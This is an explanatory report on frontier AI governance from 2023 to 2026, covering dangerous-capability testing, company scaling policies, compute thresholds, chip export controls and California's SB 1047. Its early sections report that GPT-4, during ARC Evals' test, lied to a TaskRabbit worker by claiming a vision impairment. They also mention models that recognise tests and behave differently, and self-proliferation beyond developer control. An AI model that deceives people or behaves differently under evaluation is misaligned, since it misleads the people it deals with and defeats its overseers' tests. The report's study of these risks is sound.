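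This calculation assumes that abilities grow fairly steadily with compute, but Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that new models often surprise their developers. It also assumes that testers can bring out everything a model can do. METR asked the US government's AI safety institute to say more about this problem in its draft guidance. Shevlane and colleagues also listed the ability to recognize a test as a dangerous capability. A model with this ability may behave differently while being tested, which could undermine the whole method.

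### The first tests and the first promises

ARC Evals, METR's forerunner, was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, ARC Evals connected an early version of the model to a program that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. To see whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself, the testers gave it tasks such as installing a language model on a new server and tricking a particular person into giving up a password.

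GPT-4's failure got less attention than one incident in the testing, in which the model, with a researcher's help, asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers' finding was preliminary because they could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have the final version. But they showed that an outside group could test an unreleased model for abilities that customers had not requested.

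Two months later Shevlane and colleagues proposed a governance plan based on this kind of test. The 21 co-authors included Christiano, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe, who had moved to Google DeepMind. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyberattacks, deception, building new AI systems and "self-proliferation", in which a model escapes its developer's control and pays for its own computers. They wanted developers to study weaker models before a large training run, test the new model regularly, and delay or pause training if the results were worrying enough. They also advised companies not to promise investors or customers a model by a fixed date, because such promises make it harder to stop training.

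"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) described testing by three groups: the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors. It acknowledged that there were too few auditors. It suggested that in a mature system, a risky training run could require approval from an auditor or regulator, but the rest of its plan did not depend on that requirement.

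The first commitments governments obtained were much looser. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external testing of their most powerful new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. The commitments did not specify what test result would be unacceptable, so a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway.

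### Three company policies

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels biology laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's own models at level 2. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

A week later ARC Evals published a general description of such policies, under which a developer should state which observations would make it unsafe to continue, how it would respond, and how outsiders could verify that it had done so. The group intended companies to halt if dangerous abilities appeared and carry on if the fears proved exaggerated. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part essay by someone who worked on that post, quotes its central phrase, "committing to gate scaling on concrete evaluations and empirical observations".

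OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Catastrophic misuse, such as making biological weapons; models acting autonomously | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
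| Thresholds | Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or that show low-level autonomy | Four levels in each domain: low, medium, high and critical | "Critical capability levels" in each domain, such as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop a known biological threat |
| Testing during training | Every fourfold growth in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold growth in effective compute | Aim of every sixfold growth in effective compute, and every three months of further training progress |
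| What triggers a halt | A model reaches the next level before the safeguards for that level are ready | A "high" rating after safeguards stops release; a "critical" rating after safeguards stops further development | A model crosses the warning line before safeguards are ready; the company puts release or development on hold, or takes other steps such as more precise tests |

*Have we already lost?* ranks the Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies as the next best after Anthropic's, but substantially less strict about when a company could keep a model in use. The table partly supports this. Google DeepMind could respond to a warning without halting anything. OpenAI tested most often, but it could keep developing a model it rated high as long as it did not release it. In biology, the high rating included models that let someone with basic training create a biological threat. OpenAI's protection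 against theft was therefore very important, because such a model would be stored on its servers.

Anthropic also left itself some flexibility. It described only the levels up to 3 in any detail and promised to define level 4 before training a level 3 model. If a test triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, staff were to pause and examine whether the test had been too cautious. The company also said that, after consulting governments, it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk disaster.

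Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Meta, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments went far beyond the White House text, but each company still chose its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline.

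### How much the experts agreed

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that GovAI researchers ran just before the first scaling policies. They invited 92 people between 26 April and 8 May 2023. The 51 who replied rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

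On average, 85.2 percent of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6 percent disagreed. Ninety-eight percent supported seven of the practices, including dangerous-capability evaluations, outside audits and risk assessments before release, and nobody disagreed with these. Company staff gave the highest average score across all statements, 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. This is good evidence that proposals for testing would meet little resistance inside the companies, and it may help explain why three of them wrote policies so quickly.

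Agreement was weaker on practices that would slow a company down or involve its rivals. Telling other laboratories about a planned release scored 0.4, avoiding sudden jumps in capability 0.6 and letting other laboratories scrutinize a company's work 0.7, all still positive. The survey's design also made agreement more likely, because Schuett and colleagues picked people for their expertise in this small field and drew some of the statements from things companies already did. They did not ask how dangerous a model would have to be before a company should stop, the question a scaling policy depends on.

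### The case for starting early

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky preferred a worldwide pause but supported scaling policies as the best available compromise. Someone who expects catastrophe soon and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can both sign an if-then commitment, since it requires little of the sceptic if the danger never appears.

In his fuller defense, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) addressed the weak state of the science by comparing AI with nuclear power. American regulators estimate the probability of an accident at a nuclear plant, but they mainly consider one kind of event, damage to the reactor core that releases radioactivity. AI might cause many kinds of harm, and the models that would cause the worst ones don't exist yet. To assess the risk of biological weapons, a company would need to know which steps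 AI can speed up, for which attackers and by how much. Karnofsky thought solid answers might be impossible until dangerous models had been built, and that mature methods could take decades.

Karnofsky wanted companies to treat safety rules the way they treat software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Google DeepMind had called its own framework exploratory and said it expected major changes. Karnofsky urged critics to focus less on how well a company had justified its first version and more on how often it revised the text and whether it settled its open questions. He wanted policymakers to encourage this process instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting.

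The comparison with software is flawed because a company learns quickly that a product is bad when customers complain or leave, but nobody may notice that a threshold is too loose until something terrible happens. In the meantime, the company earns money from the model. Revisions can also loosen a policy as easily as tighten it. Karnofsky had a personal connection to the subject, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and he joined the company in 2025.

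Many supporters hoped the policies would become mandatory. Schuett and colleagues described a simple path in which companies try out different practices, the best become common, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told governments at the British summit in November 2023 that scaling policies were a prototype for regulation, not a replacement.

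### The objections

Critics complained first about the wording. Anthropic's level 3 depended on whether a model "substantially" raised a risk, OpenAI's higher ratings on whether it gave "meaningfully improved" help, and Google DeepMind's levels on whether it "significantly" enabled someone. Siméon Campos, founder of the French group SaferAI, argued in October 2023 that the policies omitted the basic step of risk management, which is to state the highest acceptable probability of a disaster of a given size. Karnofsky answered that nobody can yet calculate such probabilities, which explains why companies could not prove they had met a limit. But a government can set a limit without being able to measure the risk precisely, and can then ask the developer for its best evidence.

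Outsiders also had little power to enforce the promises. Each company wrote its own policy, ran most of the tests, interpreted the results and could amend the text. Supporters replied that it is easier to hold a company to a specific public promise than to a principle such as fairness. Anthropic required its board to approve changes, but companies could still change their policies openly. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 version, describes the company as basically giving up on hard commitments.

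The third objection, a political one, came from some who wanted a pause. They feared that voluntary policies would let companies look responsible and persuade governments to wait, as Mittelstadt had argued about ethics principles in 2019. The name "responsible scaling" also implied that scaling would go on. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that a scaling policy was a better kind of pause because it set out when a company should stop and what would allow it to start again. The pause letter had been much vaguer about both. His answer works only if a company would stop when a rival did not, and no company had yet faced that choice. OpenAI already had a written safety plan, but in August 2024 it opposed a California bill that would have made such plans compulsory, which suggests that the fear about regulation was reasonable.

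### The plan in mid-2024

*Have we already lost?* describes the plan for surviving very powerful AI as its author understood it. The first step was to buy time, mainly through scaling policies and agreed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. A less popular alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use the lead to work on safety. The second step was to build AI that could do useful research, along with methods for keeping it under control. These methods only had to work on systems that doubled or tripled researchers' productivity. The third step was to use that AI labor to solve the remaining technical and political problems. People put the least effort into this step, and many hoped to improvise.

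Evaluations served the first step because companies needed them to tell when an if-then commitment applied, and because an alarming result might persuade politicians to act. The community therefore steered talented people into testing. In December 2023 METR was offering to pay for hard tasks to test AI agents on, and by May 2024 it was hiring engineers to build evaluations of AI research ability. Under this plan the community also favored Anthropic, as a place to do technical research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to gain influence over decisions about AI.

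One reader objected that this was the plan of Constellation, a research center in Berkeley where many safety researchers work, and not of the whole field, and said that Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, had put much of its work into keeping other plans possible. This affects how to explain the change. If many of the people who promoted evaluations shared an office, a fashion could have spread easily among them, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same conclusion separately.

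People who had worked on the OpenAI Charter and on verifiable claims had already concluded that companies' promises needed to be tested, and the GPT-4 exercise showed that outsiders could run such tests. The tests then became part of scaling policies, largely because of circumstances. The policies were based on the belief that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies might agree to halt later under conditions set in advance. Karnofsky had reasoned the same way in October 2023, before anyone knew how the policies would turn out.

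## Compute thresholds and chip controls under strain, 2023–2026

A scaling policy binds only the company that wrote it. A government that wants every developer of powerful models to test them has to specify which models it means, preferably before they are trained. In 2023 and 2024 the United States and the European Union both used training compute to identify these models, because a developer can calculate it in advance and a cloud provider can check it. In the same period the US government repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China could buy.

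### Estimating training compute

The simplest estimate is the one OpenAI used in 2018: the number of chips, times each chip's speed, times the share of that speed reached in practice (utilization), times the training time in seconds. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilization is 35 percent. The total is

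10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

Utilization is usually the hardest of the four to know from outside. At 20 percent the total would be 1.6 × 10^25, and at 50 percent it would be 3.9 × 10^25. All three results fall between 10^25 and 10^26, the two thresholds that governments set, so a rough estimate is enough here. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that the exact method matters little while the compute in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. They estimated that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

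### Duties above each line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set the US compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Period | October 2023 to January 2025 | Duties began in August 2025 |
| Duties on the developer | Tell the government about current and planned training; report how it protects the model's weights; share the results of safety tests | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and the facilities that house it |

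The company in the example would be subject to all of the European duties and none of the American ones. The American order mainly gave the government a way to get information, whereas the European Commission can fine developers. The EU's threshold is also only a presumption, so a company above it can argue that its model poses no unusual risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it poses such a risk.

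President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. By outside estimates, no model released by then had used more than 10^26 operations in training. xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released the following month, were probably the first. Their developers may have reported the training runs at the planning stage, but the order ended before anyone could see whether its threshold identified the right models. California legislators had used the same threshold in a 2024 bill.

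### Why a fixed line drifts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. At a threefold rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. After three years it would take 3.7 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold of 10^25. The plausible range for each halving is five to fourteen months. Even at fourteen months, the two-year figure is about 3 × 10^25, well under the American threshold.

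Companies mostly use better algorithms to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, so a fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A threshold kept at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover about 15 models a year.

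These two problems call for opposite corrections. Heim and Koessler noted that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while evidence that the models above it are harmless, or falling costs that bring small developers over it, are reasons to raise it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was supposed to rise so that it covered only a few frontier systems. A regulator who raises it will miss more of the cheap models that match the previous year's best.

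Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, for instance by training it further on examples of good answers. Heim and Koessler reported that this can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26.

The EU's guidance counts compute used after the main training run toward the total. Heim and Koessler preferred to count only the main run, because the research linking compute to performance measured only that and because later work usually added about 1 percent to the total. This argument was sensible in May 2024 but is weaker now. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on Grok 4's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, as on its main run. Epoch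 AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute in total than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model that was weaker at most reasoning tasks.

Training compute thresholds do not count the compute used to run a model. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that a developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts, with no further training. This weakens a training threshold, although the gain costs money every time someone uses it, so it spreads less easily than an ability built into the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies another weakness, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets comparable abilities with much less compute.

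Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the broadest attack on compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Lowering the thresholds would not solve this. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute that businesses and universities use, and found that a single biomedical experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A limit strict enough to stop that kind of campaign would therefore also restrict ordinary researchers. The 10^26 threshold was meant for worse harms than fake content, but a specialized biological model might also be small.

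### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accepted much of this. They argued that compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its abilities, and abilities predict its risk, but each only roughly. They still wanted thresholds, but only to identify which models deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. They compared this with American pollution rules, under which a chemical above a set concentration triggers a fuller study of the site.

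Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds because developers plan large training runs carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Risk estimates and capability tests are better guides to danger, but nobody can run them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Thresholds are also hard to evade, since a company that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler concluded that a measure this crude should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government, while more burdensome ones should wait for better evidence. They thought Hooker had misdescribed the American and European rules, which already worked mostly in this way.

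This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a harmless model loses little by filling in a form and running some tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since a model below the threshold may never undergo the tests that would have revealed the problem. The European Commission's power to add models helps only if it learns of them in time.

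The idea of using compute as a filter nevertheless gained support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised against using training compute alone and said that, if legislators used it, it might work best as a cheap first screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) still found researchers split between keeping thresholds, scrapping them and combining them with more direct measures of risk, and suggested exploring thresholds that depend on both compute and test results.

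Some advocates want thresholds to trigger much stronger measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using them to pause development, arguing that tests can find only the dangers testers think of. A panel of experts would revise the limit regularly. This reverses Heim and Koessler's rule by attaching the most burdensome duty to the crudest measure. The proposal makes sense for someone who thinks a large unknown risk justifies stopping many harmless projects. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that officials come to treat whatever a threshold covers as the danger itself and neglect how people use the systems.

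### The 2023 tightening and DeepSeek

In October 2023 the Department of Commerce closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between chips. Commerce stopped using connection speed as a test, added a limit on processing power per unit of chip area, and extended the license requirement to dozens of countries that might send chips on to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400 on the government's measure of processing power, half the 2022 limit of 4,800, but had fast memory that still made it useful for running models.

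The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the chip controls their hardest test when it released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at only $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 covered renting chips for the final run, but not salaries, earlier experiments or buying the hardware. The company reported using 2.8 million hours of H800 time, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and ran at 35 percent utilization, the total is about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. An estimate based on the model's design is nearly the same. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, or piece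 of a word, that it reads. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and read 14.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24. V3 was close to the frontier, but its training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

People drew opposite conclusions about chip controls from DeepSeek's V3. Critics said the controls had failed, or had pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, as Tim Hwang had warned in 2018. Defenders replied that companies could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 mostly showed what the loophole had let through. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, wrote that V3's cost was about in line with the normal yearly fall in prices, and that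 American companies could use the same methods with far more chips. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which chip controls don't prevent.

Defenders of the controls had the better argument about V3, since the chips predated the tighter rule. It is harder to judge whether the controls work over a longer period, because Chinese companies found other ways to get compute.

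### A rule withdrawn and two sales reversed

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which let about 18 allies buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the executive order. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it called too complex and bureaucratic.

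In April 2025 the US government required a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

That December the administration allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the government's scale, more than three times the 2022 limit. Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) trace the decision to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, 90 days of training at 35 percent utilization would provide about 4 × 10^26 operations, over a hundred times the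 amount used to train V3. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year. This wide range shows how little the government knew about where chips went after export. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international chip registry in 2024 that would address this problem, but none exists.

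Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, especially in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, which was easier than smuggling and often legal. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, China's leading AI companies still relied heavily on Nvidia chips in 2026 to train their main models. This suggests that Chinese replacements were not yet good enough and that the export ban had not cut these companies off from Nvidia chips.

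A scandal made the issue urgent in autumn 2026, when Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Officials reportedly considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed Nvidia's board. On 16 November Commerce restricted remote access. Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Cloud companies got 90 days to obtain a license, and one executive told reporters that nobody knew how to apply. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to the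 four Southeast Asian countries.

Huang had long argued that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Carrick Flynn had made a similar case in 2020, but he supported sales only if controls on chipmaking equipment came first.

### The chip bills before Congress

In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, had lobbied successfully to remove a bill giving American customers first call on AI chips from the annual defense bill. A year later lawmakers tried again with stronger measures. Beijing objected to the plan in July, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to put three bills into the defense package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

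- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also targets remote access. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that it would give Congress a larger part in reviewing export rules, which would make them harder for a president to loosen.
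- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way of tracking advanced chips abroad or monitoring inventories, so that officials can notice when chips go missing.
- **The Match Act** would push allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. If talks failed, the United States would apply its own controls to foreign companies.

The three measures had a good chance of becoming law because Congress had passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the package when Eastland wrote. According to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said the day before the approval became public that there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

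The tracking bill may accomplish less than its name implies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that the version a House committee passed in March would let Commerce rely on periodic audits of the buyer's premises and take up to a year to impose any mechanism. Rehman wanted random inspections like those for nuclear material, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

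### New evidence and new governments

Researchers knew the main weaknesses of compute thresholds before DeepSeek's models appeared. In February 2024, four months after the American order, Sastry and colleagues listed better algorithms and dangerous low-compute models as problems. That May, Heim and Koessler proposed using thresholds only as a first filter. The problems then appeared in practice with DeepSeek and the reasoning models. These models came too late to explain the proposal to limit thresholds to a first filter, although they may have helped it spread in 2025. If researchers narrowed the role of thresholds in response to evidence, it was earlier evidence, such as the estimates of post-training gains that Heim and Koessler cited.

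Amodei also moved away from compute limits in late 2026. In September he had suggested two ways of slowing AI development: capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. By 30 November he preferred capability thresholds. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, attributes this to incentives, since under thresholds a company could continue by making its models safer, while a compute cap slows everyone regardless. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose a cap, because it buys enormous amounts of compute. Capability thresholds require someone to measure dangerous abilities reliably, and the difficulty of doing so made compute limits attractive in the first place. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no specific values.

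New evidence did little to change the law. Trump revoked the executive order because he and his party opposed it as a burden on innovation, not because the 10^26 threshold had become outdated. The H20 and H200 decisions followed lobbying and trade talks with China. The chip bills advanced after a scandal, in a Congress where both parties already wanted tougher limits. Different pressures might loosen export controls again, and the Overwatch Act's sponsors wanted to make that harder.

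Within the safety community, support for chip controls has been steadier than the policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it sought cooperation with China on safety. His reason, as InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), was that a lead over China gives American companies room to develop AI more carefully. He puts that lead at sometimes 6 to 12 months, so the controls could protect at most about that much extra time. Unlike the 2022 rule, his proposal would also put binding safety duties on American companies. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, backed the three bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass, though he admitted he had not read them in full.

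## State legislation, 2024–2026

By early 2024 Congress had passed no licensing law, and President Biden's executive order required developers only to report on their largest models. That February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate those models in California. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener said that he would support a federal law, but that Congress was slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to lead in the meantime.

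California was the obvious place to try state legislation. According to Governor Newsom (2024), it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A state can also regulate companies based elsewhere that sell to its residents, so moving out of California does little to help a developer avoid its laws. Wiener's party, the Democrats, held large majorities in both chambers of the legislature.

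The safety community helped write the bill. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction; the youth group Encode Justice; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit with no particular interest in catastrophic risk. The nonprofit contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own.

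### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar thresholds.

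Heim and Koessler had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. At that price, a developer would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halved, that figure would rise to 2.9 × 10^26. The dollar condition kept small companies out, but it also meant that the bill would exempt larger training runs as chips got cheaper. Heim told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would be covered.

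Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, which was similar to a scaling policy. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure, the safeguards and the conditions for shutting the model down in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

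Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

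Developers would also have needed to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model they controlled. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that this "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. The limit to copies the developer controlled largely answers her objection, since Meta would not have had to disable a model running on someone else's computer. But before publishing a model's weights, Meta would still have had to judge what other people might do with it, and that could have discouraged open releases.

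The remaining parts of the bill were meant to let outsiders check and punish:

- **Audits.** From January 2026 an independent auditor would examine compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
- **Incident reports.** Developers had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about events such as the theft of a model's weights.
- **Whistleblowers.** Companies could not stop or punish employees who warned the state about violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to offer an anonymous internal channel.
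- **Cloud companies.** Operators of very large clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.
- **Liability.** The Attorney General could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could add a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

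For a model that cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, which is small next to a harm of $500 million. Damages would have mattered more. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with rivals' protocols, so a company with a weaker one would have been easier to sue.

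### The August amendments

An earlier version of SB 1047 was stricter. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, describes the changes. Wiener removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He also dropped the threat of perjury charges and the rules on uniform pricing. The state could no longer collect civil penalties for a violation that had caused no harm or imminent danger. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. In return, they had to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them to a regulator.

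Anthropic had asked for much of this. In July, Anthropic (2024) had refused to support the bill unless legislators replaced enforcement before any harm occurred with deterrence. Under its proposal, companies would write any protocol they chose, describe it truthfully, and share liability if its defects led to a catastrophe. The company argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Even its own scaling policy, which its chief executive had helped to draft over several months, had proved ambiguous when staff first applied it to a product.

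In August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It regretted that the amendments had kept the 72-hour deadline and the rules for cloud companies. It also criticized the bill's supporters for underestimating, until very late, the harm that clumsy rules could do.

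### Who fought over it

AI companies disagreed about California's SB 1047. Elon Musk supported it (Fortune, 2024), while OpenAI (2024) opposed it, arguing that biological and nuclear risks were national security matters for the federal government. That was somewhat consistent with its chief executive's request to the Senate a year earlier for licensing, but OpenAI was opposing the only binding bill that had a chance of passing. Meta and Google warned that the bill would harm innovation, and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter opposing the bill with the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to The Markup (2024).

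Researchers were also divided, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell backing the bill and Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposing it. Some employees broke with their companies and said in a statement, covered by Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), that the most powerful models might soon bring severe risks and that testing for those risks was feasible.

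Opponents also criticized the bill for its origins. Garry Tan, who ran Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporting organizations with "EA just doing EA things", referring to effective altruism, Fortune reported. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto it. The bill still passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Californians favored it by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Alexander reports.

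### Testing Newsom's reason

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that rules should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He rejected OpenAI's argument against state regulation, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

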